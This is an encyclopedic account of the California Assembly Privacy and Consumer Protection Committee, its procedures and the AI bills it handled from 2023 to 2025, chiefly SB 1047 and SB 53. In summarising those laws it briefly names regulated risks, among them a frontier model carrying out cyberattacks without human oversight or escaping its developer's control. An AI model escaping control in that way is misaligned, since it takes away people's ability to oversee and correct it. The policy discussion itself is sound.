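# The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee and State AI Bills

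## The committee, its powers and its work up to 2023

The Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection is a standing committee of the California State Assembly, the 80-member lower house of the state legislature. As a policy committee, it judges bills on their substance and can amend, pass or stop them. It had 15 members in 2025 and 2026. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democrat from the San Francisco Bay Area, has chaired it since November 2023.

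The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists its formal jurisdiction on its website as privacy, personal information, data security, information technology, false advertising, charitable solicitations, weights and measures, and consumer protection generally. It also oversees the state's Department of Technology. Artificial intelligence is not on the list, but most AI bills reach the committee because they involve one of the listed subjects. An AI system is information technology, it often runs on personal data, and companies sell it to consumers.

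The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's jurisdiction over a bill depends on the bill's text at the time. AB 2370, a 2024 bill (AB marks a bill that began in the Assembly, SB one that began in the Senate), would originally have stopped community colleges from replacing teachers with AI. Its author then replaced that ban with rules on teachers' qualifications, and the bill left the committee's jurisdiction, according to the committee's *2023-24 Legislative Bill Summary*. Other committees also have jurisdiction over some AI bills. The same summary lists one on lawyers' use of AI that died in the Judiciary Committee and one on AI voices in robocalls that died in the Communications and Conveyance Committee.

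### How a bill moves through the committee

A new bill must be in print for 30 days before any committee acts on it. The Assembly Rules Committee decides which policy committees receive it. The Privacy Committee has no vote on that decision and gains power over the bill only once it receives it. The chair holds much of that power.

The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *2025–2026 Committee Rules* require a bill's author to fill in a background worksheet at least ten days before the proposed hearing. The chair may decline to schedule a bill if the paperwork is late or inadequate, and the committee sets hearing dates at its discretion. If the committee does not hear and pass a bill, the bill dies without reaching the floor. Two AI bills by Assemblymember Evan Low died in the committee in 2024, one on watermarks for AI-made content and one on payments to people who lose their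 jobs to automation.

Committee staff then write the committee analysis, a public report that explains the bill, sets out the arguments on each side and often proposes amendments. They must publish it at least 24 hours before the hearing. Organizations that want their position mentioned in the analysis must send a letter by noon on the Tuesday of the week before the hearing.

The bill's author and the committee do most of their bargaining over amendments before the hearing. The rules encourage this because the chair may hold a bill until staff have studied any substantive change that is offered at the hearing and was not described in the analysis. Members can adopt amendments by a majority of those present and voting, and an author who rejects a proposed change has to find the votes for the bill without it.

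Passing the bill is harder than amending it because passage takes a majority of the whole membership. On a committee of 15, that means eight ayes, however many members attend, so an absence or abstention has the same effect as a no. A tie defeats the motion. A defeated bill's author can ask for one reconsideration, which the committee must grant within 15 legislative days.

The rules also bar the chair from presiding over a hearing on a bill of which the chair is the sole or lead author, but not from voting on the bill. This matters for Bauer-Kahan, who wrote six of the AI bills described in the committee's *2025 Legislative Bill Summary*.

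After the vote the committee loses control of the bill. Many AI bills have a double referral, meaning they go to two policy committees in turn, and the second committee, often Judiciary, can rewrite what the first agreed. The Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan lists product liability, tort liability and the Civil Code among Judiciary's subjects, so a bill that lets people sue over an AI system will usually go there.

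Any bill that would cost the state money goes next to the Appropriations Committee. In the Assembly, that committee places bills costing roughly $150,000 a year or more on its suspense file, a list it clears in a single hearing without testimony. The chair reads out which bills advance and which are held, usually without giving reasons. The Privacy Committee has no formal part in this, but one of its members, Oakland Democrat Buffy Wicks, has chaired Appropriations since late 2023.

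Bills that pass in committee go to the Assembly floor, where an ordinary bill needs 41 votes, and then to the Senate, which has its own policy committees. By June 2026 these included the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee (*Agenda*, 2026), a close counterpart to the Assembly committee. If the Senate amends a bill, the Assembly must agree to the changes. The governor then signs or vetoes the bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house.

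Senate bills reach the committee only after the Senate has passed them. SB 1047, the 2024 bill on the most capable AI models, was one of these. The Senate must approve any changes the committee makes to such a bill.

The committee can also introduce its own bills, and its chair can call informational hearings between sessions with the Speaker's approval. The Speaker, who leads the Assembly, also appoints committee chairs.

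### Earlier chairs, the CCPA and the design code

Speaker Toni Atkins created the committee for the 2015–16 session. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2014) already lists it on December 3, 2014, with Mike Gatto, a Los Angeles Democrat, as chair. The Los Angeles Times' *New California Assembly privacy panel is 'the key committee to watch'* (2015) reported that Atkins wanted it to deal with the use and abuse of digital information about Californians' health, finances, education and shopping. Many members asked for one of the 11 seats. Gatto's first plans included a bill on the storage of human genetic data.

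Ed Chau, one of the original members, chaired the committee in the 2017–18 session, when the Legislature passed the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 (CCPA), the state's general privacy law. The act gives people the right to know what personal information a business collects about them, to have it deleted and to stop its sale. Chau wrote the bill, AB 375, but the committee had a smaller part in the law than his authorship suggests. When the policy committees heard AB 375 in 2017, it was a narrower measure to restore federal privacy rules for broadband providers, according to the committee's *2017-2018 Legislative Summary* (2019). Lawmakers replaced that text with the CCPA in June 2018, rushing to head off a ballot initiative, and Governor Jerry Brown signed the bill on June 28.

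The committee had more influence over what came after. Chau held an informational hearing on the new act, with witnesses from retailers, internet companies and civil liberties groups, and bills to amend it began to arrive in 2019. On April 23 the committee considered a bill to exempt data about employees, which staff explained in the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *AB 25 (Chau)* (2019). Another bill on that day's agenda would have narrowed the definition of personal information. Staff warned in the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *AB 873 (Irwin)* (2019) that the narrower definition might exclude types of data that do identify a particular person.

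Jesse Gabriel, a Democrat from Woodland Hills, succeeded Chau on June 2, 2021, according to his office's *Jesse Gabriel Appointed Chair of the Assembly Committee on Privacy* (2021). The best-known bill to pass through the committee under Gabriel was AB 2273 of 2022, the Age-Appropriate Design Code, which Wicks wrote with the Republican Jordan Cunningham. It required online services that people under 18 are likely to use to assess the risks to children in writing before launching a new feature, use high privacy settings by default, and either estimate users' ages or give every user the protections meant for children. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2022, and it was to take effect in July 2024.

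NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in December 2022, arguing that the law violated the First Amendment. In NetChoice v. Bonta, federal district judge Beth Labson Freeman blocked the whole law in September 2023. Freeman held that it regulated speech and that the state had not shown its provisions would protect children. Estimating ages, for example, might lead companies to collect more data about children.

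In August 2024 the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals upheld only part of that order. It kept the block on the risk assessments, because they made companies give the state opinions on whether children might see harmful content. It lifted the rest of the block and told Freeman to reconsider it by examining the law's full range of uses, as the Supreme Court had stressed the month before. In March 2025 Freeman blocked the whole law again, ruling that its reach depended on the content a service carried. California appealed again.

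The appeals court's reasoning matters for AI bills, many of which also rely on written risk assessments. The judges objected to the state asking about disfavored speech, not to risk assessments in general. They suggested that a duty to measure and report other risks of a product might be lawful.

### Two bills on automated decisions in 2023

By 2023 the committee had a separate heading for AI, with three resolutions and only three bills under it. Two of the bills dealt with automated decision systems (ADS), software that produces a score, classification or recommendation used to assist or replace a human decision. One of the resolutions, which never left the committee, urged a six-month federal moratorium on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4.

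AB 302, a more modest bill by the San Diego Democrat Chris Ward, required the Department of Technology to list every high-risk ADS that state agencies use, develop, buy or propose. A system is high-risk if its decisions have a legal or similarly significant effect, for example on a person's access to housing, education, employment, credit or health care, or in criminal justice. Newsom signed the bill on October 13, 2023. The department must report to the Privacy Committee every year until 2029, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 302 (Ward)* (2023).

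The first inventory listed no high-risk systems. The department had written to 204 agencies, and none of the 198 that answered reported one, according to the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025). Reporters found this hard to believe. KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026) recounts that the corrections department had used COMPAS, a program that scores prisoners, for at least a decade, and that a fraud detection system at the employment department had paused benefits for 600,000 people over one week in December 2020.

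The second report, in June 2026, listed six systems in use, one in development and one that an agency had abandoned. They included COMPAS and a fraud detection tool at the employment department. The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026) also describes the California Static Risk Assessment, which gives each prisoner a score from 1 to 5 for the risk of reoffending. Prisoners who score 5 cannot join certain community reentry programs and are supervised more closely on parole.

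Some of these systems were years old, so the earlier count of zero reflected a failure to report them. In the first round, the department had put the legal definition on a form and left each agency to apply it. In the second, it interviewed only the agencies that had reported a high-risk system, and six of them then withdrew their entries. An agency that had wrongly answered "none" could correct its answer in a supplementary survey but was not interviewed. A July commentary in CalMatters (2026) was harsher, concluding that laws of this kind fail even to inform the public of what the government is doing.

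AB 331 was Bauer-Kahan's first attempt at a general law on automated decisions, and it reached private companies as well as government. It covered "automated decision tools", meaning AI systems made or adapted to be a controlling factor in decisions about such things as jobs, housing, health care, loans, schooling or parole. Staff set out its terms in the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *AB 331 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2023):

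- Developers, who make the tools, and deployers, who use them on people, would each write a yearly impact assessment and send it to the state's Civil Rights Department. The fine for not sending one was $10,000, and each day of use counted as a new violation.
- Developers would tell deployers about a tool's known limits, the type of data used to train it and how they had tested it.
- Deployers would notify people before or when using a tool on them. If the tool alone made the decision, a person could ask for another process, where that was technically feasible.
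- Deployers could not use a tool that contributed to discrimination against groups that state law protects.
- From 2026, people could sue over violations.

Deployers with fewer than 25 employees escaped the impact assessments unless their tools affected 1,000 or more people a year.

Staff favored the bill in their analysis, writing that California should "get a handle on ADTs [automated decision tools] while we still can". They pointed out that the bill dictated only one outcome, the ban on discrimination, and otherwise made companies think about their tools before using them. Their main cautionary example was an error-prone system in Michigan that had wrongly accused 40,000 people of unemployment fraud.

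Nineteen business associations, led by the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed AB 331. In a letter to the committee, CalChamber's *AB 331 (Bauer-Kahan) Automated Decision Tools* (2023), they accepted the aim of reducing bias but argued that bias arises whether a person or a machine makes the decision. That is true, and it is a fair objection to rules that single out software, but it does not address the staff's point about Michigan, where one faulty system repeated its error tens of thousands of times.

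The committee passed the bill with amendments on April 11, 2023, by 8 votes to 3, and Judiciary passed it a week later by the same margin. Appropriations put it on the suspense file on May 17 and held it there the next day, according to FastDemocracy's *AB 331*. Appropriations does not have to explain such decisions. The bill became a two-year bill, which meant it carried over into the second year of the session, and died on January 31, 2024. It would have bound private businesses, while the year's other ADS bill, which the privacy committee also approved and which became law, required a list from state agencies.

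### A new chair and a heavier load

Bauer-Kahan was an ordinary member of the committee when it heard AB 331. Robert Rivas became Speaker in the summer of 2023 and reshuffled the chairs that November, moving Gabriel to the Budget Committee and making Bauer-Kahan chair of Privacy. In an interview the following January, Bauer-Kahan named protecting children online and guarding against AI's harms as priorities. Titus Wu reported in *AI To Be Top Focus for California Privacy Committee, Chair Says* that Bauer-Kahan expected to play a significant role because any AI bill would probably have to pass through the committee.

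The committee's own figures support this. In all of 2017–18 it received 119 bills and had no category for AI. It classified a bill requiring some bots to identify themselves under consumer protection. The table combines the two later summaries with the committee's *2023 Legislative Bill Summary*. The table's last two columns cover bills on all subjects.

| Year | Bills received | AI bills among them | Bills heard | Of those heard, signed into law |
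|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 67 | 3 | 52 | 27 |
| 2024 | 96 | 22 | 80 | 41 |
| 2025 | 90 | 20 | 83 | 35 |

The AI figure for 2024 is probably too low. The committee's subject counts for that year add up to 81 bills, 15 short of its total, and the AI chapter for the two-year session describes 32 bills, while the count gives 25. The 2025 chapter also describes more bills than the count of 20, but some bills there appear under several headings. These discrepancies don't change the trend much. AI's share rose from about one bill in 20 to more than one in five within a year, and stayed there.

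Hearings have become crowded as a result. Bauer-Kahan opened a hearing on April 21, 2026 with 24 bills on the agenda, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). That was nearly half as many as the committee heard in all of 2023. Eight of the 24 were on the consent calendar, which is for bills that nobody on the committee wants to debate. For the rest, each side could call two witnesses.

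## 2024: SB 1047 and the first large group of AI laws

SB 1047 was the most disputed AI bill of 2024. Its author, San Francisco Democrat Scott Wiener, wanted companies to check the most capable general-purpose AI models, called frontier models, for catastrophic dangers before releasing them. The Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May. The Privacy Committee heard it on June 18 and changed much of its structure.

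### What SB 1047 required

The bill applied to "covered models", defined as those that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, using computing power that cost more than $100 million at market prices. The most advanced models of the time had used about a tenth as much computing, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1047* (2024). The bill would not have covered any known model at first.

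The bill was meant to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage, and harm on the same scale from a model committing what would be a serious crime if a person did it. As the committee proposed to amend it, the bill had these main requirements:

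- Before training a covered model, its developer would protect it against theft and misuse, build in a way to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol that included the tests it would run.
- Before using or releasing the model, the developer would assess whether it could cause a critical harm and put safeguards in place.
- Afterwards the developer would certify its compliance every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours.
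- Operators of large computing clusters would identify any customer buying enough computing power to train a covered model.

The attorney general could seek penalties of up to 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labor, for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones. The bill also included whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster, CalCompute.

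### What the committee changed

Staff left the general case for the bill to an earlier Senate analysis and concentrated on the amendments. One of the largest amendments removed the "limited duty exemption". Under this exemption, a developer could avoid most of the bill's requirements by certifying that a model had no hazardous capabilities, even before the model existed.

CalChamber called this a "catch-22", because developers had to know what a model could do before training it, but could only find out by training it. That overstated the problem, since a developer without the exemption could still train a model by meeting the bill's full safety requirements. Staff agreed that the exemption made no sense, but business did not want their remedy, which would require every developer of a covered model to write a protocol and assess the risks.

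The committee also amended the bill to make developers responsible for derivatives of their models as well as the originals. The earlier text exempted "derivative" models from most requirements and counted even an unaltered copy as a derivative, so a company could have trained a model, copied it to other machines and used the copy without meeting those requirements.

The "full shutdown" requirement had alarmed open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to download and cannot switch off other people's copies. The amendment limited this requirement to models and derivatives that the developer controlled. The shutdown switch could be in the hardware that trained or ran a model, so a downloaded model would not need one built in.

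Staff also objected to the word "refrain" in the bill's requirement that developers refrain from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Citing a dictionary, they thought the word might only require developers to try not to release one. That reading is strained, since the text used "shall" before "refrain", but the committee replaced the wording with a plain prohibition.

The bill excluded harms that a person could have caused almost as easily without the model. Staff pointed out that this might excuse the maker of a robot that went on a stabbing spree, because the maker could have picked up a knife instead. Another change replaced this exclusion with one that covered only harms from information that was already public. Staff called the new version imperfect, and Wiener agreed to keep working on it.

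Setting the thresholds was the hardest problem. Staff thought 10^26 operations might be too high or too low, and noted that the European Union used 10^25. They were more worried about fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on new data. The original developer stayed responsible for a fine-tuned copy until someone had spent 3 × 10^25 operations on it, nearly a third of the computing that made a model covered by the bill. Beyond that, whoever did the fine-tuning became the responsible developer.

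Staff doubted that any company could vouch for a model after so much extra training. OpenAI had said that its models' behavior began to change after 50 to 100 examples, which staff estimated at roughly 200,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process. GPT-4's original training had reportedly used 13 trillion tokens, a leaked figure that staff warned might be unreliable but was probably of the right order of magnitude. Thirty percent of that is almost 4 trillion tokens, about 20 million times the amount that can begin to change a model's behavior.

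A change in behavior is not necessarily dangerous, so this arithmetic does not show where the threshold should be. The committee left both numbers in place until 2027. After that, the Frontier Model Division, a state office the bill would create, could revise them by regulation as evidence came in, but only the Legislature could change the $100 million test.

The committee also made outside audits mandatory. The earlier text had offered auditors optional accreditation. From 2028, a developer would need a certificate from an accredited auditor before using or releasing a covered model.

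The Division would thus choose the auditors and help decide which models the law covered. The committee added a five-member Board of Frontier Models to supervise the Division. The governor would appoint one member each from the open-source community, the AI industry and academia. The Assembly Speaker and the Senate Rules Committee would appoint the other two.

### The hearing and the vote

CalChamber's lobbyist, Ronak Daylami, told the committee that these changes were the most substantial so far but did "very little" about the bill's fundamental problems. According to the transcript in CalMatters, Daylami still objected to the thresholds, the shutdown requirement and, above all, developers' liability for what other people did with their models. The privacy committee left the question of liability to the Judiciary Committee.

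Jacqui Irwin, a Democrat on the committee, asked what the safety tests involved. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and took no position on the bill, estimated that they took weeks and cost between hundreds of thousands of dollars and several million. That would be at most a few percent of the cost of a $100 million training run. His estimate was evidence against the claim that testing would be ruinously expensive, but it did not address the objection about liability.

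Joe Patterson, the Republican vice chair, complained that he had had too little time to hear from the people affected by such a big rewrite. Bauer-Kahan apologized for the timetable and said staff had been sending emails "long into the night". The committee passed the bill 8 to 0. Its three Republicans, Patterson, Diane Dixon and Josh Hoover, did not vote, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Committee Rollcalls* (2024).

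### From Judiciary to the veto

The Judiciary Committee passed the bill with further amendments on July 2, by 9 votes to 1. The Appropriations Committee put it on the suspense file and released it on August 15, by 11 votes to 3, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The released bill included another large set of amendments, this time from Wiener.

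Many of these followed suggestions from the AI company Anthropic, according to press reports cited in IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*. In a letter offering support if Wiener amended the bill, Anthropic had asked for a law that deterred companies from causing harm, in place of one that enforced detailed rules before any harm occurred. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at one of the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, also credited academics and open-source developers. The main changes, listed in Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, were these:

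- Developers would face civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.
- They would have to take "reasonable care", a familiar standard in injury law, where the earlier text asked for "reasonable assurance" of safety.
- The Frontier Model Division disappeared, and its main powers went to the existing Government Operations Agency.
- Anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning a model would have no duties under the bill.
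- False certifications would no longer count as perjury.

The first of these brought the bill closer to how Wiener had described it to the Privacy Committee in June, when he said the attorney general could sue only after a catastrophe. Anthropic (2024) said in a letter that the amended bill could meaningfully improve the prevention of serious risks, but remained concerned that its auditing rules still allowed some enforcement before harm occurred.

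The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) kept most of the Privacy Committee's work. It left out the limited duty exemption, still held developers responsible for copies of their models, and kept the narrower shutdown rule and the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. The thresholds could still change from 2027, but the Government Operations Agency would now set them, with the Board's approval.

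The Board grew to nine members. Audits would now be yearly and start in 2026, two years earlier than the committee had proposed, but a developer no longer needed an auditor's certificate before releasing a model. Wiener also kept a promise to the committee by moving CalCompute toward the University of California.

The Assembly passed SB 1047 on August 28 by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next day by 30 to 9. JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024) gave the Assembly vote as 49 to 15 and reported that Elon Musk supported the bill and Nancy Pelosi criticized it.

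Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also criticized the bill for ignoring whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data, and for applying strict standards to even the basic functions of a large model.

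The point about small models is valid. The committee had made the computing threshold adjustable, but no regulator could have applied the bill to a dangerous model that cost less than $100 million to train. However, this gap is a reason to cover more models, and it does not justify leaving the largest ones unregulated in the meantime. The complaint about basic functions is weaker, because a model that can help someone build a weapon can do so even if most of its customers use it for basic tasks.

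Newsom did accept that California should act before a catastrophe and did not have to wait for Congress. Senator Scott Wiener called the veto "a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations" in his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. Newsom then convened an expert group on frontier models, whose work preceded Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

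### The other bills of 2024

Newsom also noted in his message that he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the previous 30 days. The table lists the year's main AI bills and some related bills on privacy and social media. Outcomes are from 2024 unless a later date appears. An asterisk marks three laws missing from the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's summary of the session because they went through other committees.

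| Subject | Bill and author | What it does, or would have done | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | AB 2013 (Irwin) | Makes developers of generative AI publish information about their training data | Signed; applies from January 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it in December 2025 |
| | SB 942 (Becker) | Makes large generative AI providers mark AI-made content and offer a tool to detect it | Signed; AB 853 of 2025 delayed its start to August 2026 |
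| | AB 3211 (Wicks) | Would have set wider labeling rules, also covering camera makers and large platforms | Died in the Senate |
| Personal data | AB 1008 (Bauer-Kahan) | Confirms that the CCPA covers personal information an AI system can output | Signed |
| | SB 1223 (Becker) | Adds data from measuring a person's nervous system to the CCPA's sensitive information | Signed |
| | AB 2877 (Bauer-Kahan) | Would have required permission to train AI on the data of children under 16 | Died in Senate Appropriations |
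| Definitions and state use | AB 2885 (Bauer-Kahan) | Puts one definition of AI into several state laws | Signed |
| | SB 896 (Dodd) | Orders a study of AI threats to critical infrastructure and disclaimers on some AI-written state messages | Signed |
| Digital replicas | AB 1836 (Bauer-Kahan) | Lets the heirs of dead celebrities sue over unauthorized replicas | Signed |
| | AB 2602 (Kalra) | Voids vague contract terms on replicas of performers who had no lawyer or union to negotiate for them | Signed |
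| Sexual images | SB 926 (Wahab) | Makes it a crime to create and distribute harmful intimate deepfakes of real people without consent | Signed |
| | SB 981 (Wahab) | Makes social media platforms take reports of sexual deepfakes and remove them | Signed |
| | AB 1831 (Berman) | Extends child pornography laws to AI-made images | Signed |
| Elections | AB 2355 (Wendy Carrillo) | Requires a disclaimer on political committees' ads made or substantially altered with AI | Signed |
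| | AB 2655 (Berman)* | Told large platforms to block or label deceptive election content | Signed; struck down in August 2025 |
| | AB 2839 (Pellerin)* | Banned the knowing distribution of certain deceptive election content | Signed; mostly blocked in October 2024 and struck down in August 2025 |
| Health care | AB 3030 (Calderon) | Requires a disclaimer on AI-written messages to patients unless a health practitioner has reviewed them | Signed |
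| | SB 1120 (Becker) | Leaves decisions to deny care as medically unnecessary to physicians and other licensed professionals | Signed |
| Children, calls and schools | SB 976 (Skinner) | Restricts addictive social media feeds for minors | Signed; in September 2025 an appeals court let most of it stand for now but blocked a rule on hiding "like" counts |
| | AB 2905 (Low) | Makes robocalls disclose AI-generated voices | Signed |
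| | AB 2876 (Berman)* | Brings AI literacy into the state's planning of school curricula | Signed |

Many of the laws that passed require disclosure or extend an existing law to AI. Two bills that failed would have gone further. AB 3211 would have regulated camera makers and platforms as well as AI companies, and AB 2877 would have limited the data that companies could use to train AI.

Some of the successful bills also became narrower before they passed. According to the legal blog Byte Back (2024), Irwin told the Assembly that Senate amendments had removed most of the opposition to AB 2013 by limiting the bill to generative AI and to systems released after January 2022. SB 942 applied only to providers with more than a million monthly users. The Privacy Committee had passed it on the same day and by the same vote as SB 1047, with the same three Republicans abstaining.

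AB 1008 may matter more than its short text suggests. The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA), which writes rules under the CCPA and enforces it, argued that people should have the usual rights over personal information inside an AI system, including the right to ask a company to delete or correct it.

A federal court struck down the two election laws in Kohls v. Bonta. Christopher Kohls, who had posted a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign ad with an AI-made voice, sued over them in September 2024. The social media company X and the satirical site the Babylon Bee later filed their own challenges. In October, federal judge John Mendez blocked most of AB 2839, finding that it restricted satire and other protected speech when narrower remedies were available.

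Mendez struck down both laws in August 2025. AB 2655 conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post, and AB 2839 violated the First Amendment. The case did not concern AB 2355, the election bill that had gone through the Privacy Committee. That law requires only a disclaimer on a political committee's own ads.

### AB 2930, the second bill on automated decisions

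After AB 331 died in January 2024, Bauer-Kahan tried again to pass a general law on automated decisions. Her new bill, AB 2930, covered systems that were a "substantial factor" in consequential decisions about people, a looser test than AB 331's "controlling factor". It would have barred companies from making or using tools that discriminated, much as a new Colorado law did.

The bill got further than AB 331. It left the Privacy Committee and passed the Assembly on May 21 with 50 votes, and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it on July 2 by 9 to 2, according to the bill tracker LegiPlex. On August 15 the Senate Appropriations Committee passed it by 4 to 2, but with amendments that limited it to employment decisions such as hiring and firing and removed its coverage of state agencies' own use of AI.

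The August cuts left little of a bill that was also meant to cover housing, credit and health care. On August 31, the last day of the session, it went to the Senate's inactive file, which holds bills without a vote, and it died there. The cuts are probably why, since they had removed most of what Bauer-Kahan wanted without settling the dispute over the rest. She returned to the broader approach the next year with AB 1018.

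## 2025: SB 53 and the companion chatbot bills

Wiener's second bill on frontier models, SB 53, became law on September 29, 2025, a year to the day after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. It makes the largest AI companies publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and follow those plans, but the companies set their own standards. The Privacy Committee voted on the bill twice, adding several requirements in July and accepting a version in September that dropped the most demanding of them.

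### From the veto to a disclosure bill

Newsom's expert group, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, published its final report in June 2025. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, led the group. They recommended that AI companies disclose their risk assessments and report serious incidents, and that the law protect whistleblowers. They compared AI companies' private knowledge of their models to the tobacco industry's concealed knowledge that smoking causes cancer. They also called for independent evaluation, because developers alone could not fully understand the risks.

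When the Senate passed SB 53 by 37 votes to 0, the bill dealt mainly with whistleblowers and CalCompute, the public computing cluster from SB 1047. Wiener added the disclosure rules after the report came out. SB 1047 would have penalized developers for harm, but under SB 53 a company breaks the law if it fails to publish or report what the bill requires, or to do what it promised. This approach fit Newsom's demand for rules based on evidence because the disclosures could provide evidence for stricter rules later.

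### What the committee added in July

The committee heard the bill on July 16. Staff had negotiated a long set of amendments with Wiener. The most ambitious would require a yearly independent audit of whether each developer had followed its own safety plan. In the committee's July analysis, staff compared developers that assess themselves to students who grade their own exams. Critics had warned that there were too few qualified AI auditors, so the audits would not start until 2030. Staff argued that a legal requirement would itself help the auditing market grow.

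The other main amendments were these:

- The bill would apply only to companies with more than $100 million in yearly revenue that had used more than 10^26 operations to train a model.
- Developers would publish the capability levels at which they considered a model dangerous, and tell the attorney general when a model first reached one.
- They would disclose whether they could shut down the models they controlled, but would not have to be able to.
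- They would report an incident that threatened imminent death or serious injury to a suitable authority within 24 hours. They would have 15 days to report any incident to the attorney general.
- Fines would range from up to $10,000 for an unknowing violation that endangered nobody to up to $10 million for repeated, knowing violations that created a serious danger.

Staff wanted the capability levels published so that outside experts could test models against them. Companies already used such levels. Google, for example, had disclosed that Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed the company's early-warning level for help with cyberattacks.

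The revenue test was less consistent with the working group's report. Staff justified it by citing doubts raised in the report about computing power as a measure, but the report also cautioned against thresholds based on company size, because small developers can build influential and risky models. It gave China's DeepSeek as an example. Staff took the $100 million figure from a proposal by Anthropic.

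The committee passed the amended bill 10 to 0, with five members not voting. Diane Dixon, by then the Republican vice chair, had abstained on SB 1047 but voted for SB 53. Bauer-Kahan said developers "will be defining their own safety protocols" and would then have to follow them, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025).

### The late amendments and the second hearing

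The audits were still in the bill when the Assembly Appropriations Committee analyzed it on August 20. Wiener removed them on September 5, when he amended the bill on the Assembly floor after talks with interested groups and Newsom's administration. The changes were so large that the bill went back to the Privacy Committee under Assembly Rule 77.2. It was the only bill on the committee's agenda for September 11, near the end of that year's session.

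In September, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the changes to the bill in their analysis. The bill lost its graded fines as well as the audits, and the maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million. The revenue threshold for the strictest requirements rose to $500 million. The attorney general could no longer update the definition of a large developer, and contractors, including outside safety testers, lost their whistleblower protection. Companies would send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they used internally, instead of publishing their assessments as the July version had required.

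A less noticeable change concerned the theft of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. In July, the bill counted any unauthorized access to them as a critical safety incident. By September, it counted only access that led to death or injury. The state may therefore not learn of a theft until someone has been hurt, even though a thief can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

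CalChamber and two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, still opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it further. They quoted the working group's warning about company size and complained that a company could pay $1 million for a paperwork error. The first objection has merit, because the bill exempts a smaller developer of an equally powerful model from publishing a safety plan. The second is weaker, because the penalty depends on the severity of the violation, and the $1 million maximum is less than 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue of any company that could have to pay it.

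Anthropic supported the bill. It argued in its letter that companies might otherwise cut back their safety programs and disclosures in order to compete.

At the hearing, Dixon asked whether malicious people would obey such a law. Wiener replied that the large companies could design their models to be harder to misuse, according to the transcript in CalMatters. Bauer-Kahan added that whistleblowers could alert the state to dangers it would otherwise miss.

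The committee passed SB 53 by 12 to 1 without changing it. Republican Alexandra Macedo voted no, and fellow Republicans Carl DeMaio and Joe Patterson did not vote, according to the committee's roll call. The full Assembly passed the bill the next day by 59 to 7, and the Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

The law kept several of the committee's July amendments, including the 24-hour deadline, the published capability levels and a yearly public summary of incidents. It also kept the committee's lower threshold for catastrophe, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries instead of more than 100.

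### What the law requires

The signed text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning by the developer counts toward that total. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

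A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. The main requirements are these:

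- **Safety framework:** Large developers publish and follow a plan that covers how they test for catastrophic risks, reduce them, protect model weights and respond to incidents. They review it every year and must publish and justify any material change within 30 days.
- **Transparency report:** Every frontier developer publishes basic facts about a new model, such as its intended uses, by the time of release. Large developers add summaries of their risk assessments and of any outside evaluators' part in them.
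- **Incident reports:** Developers report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must also tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.
- **Whistleblowers:** Developers may not punish employees who work on the risk of such incidents for reporting a specific and substantial danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel.
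- **Penalties:** The attorney general alone can sue, for up to $1 million per violation.

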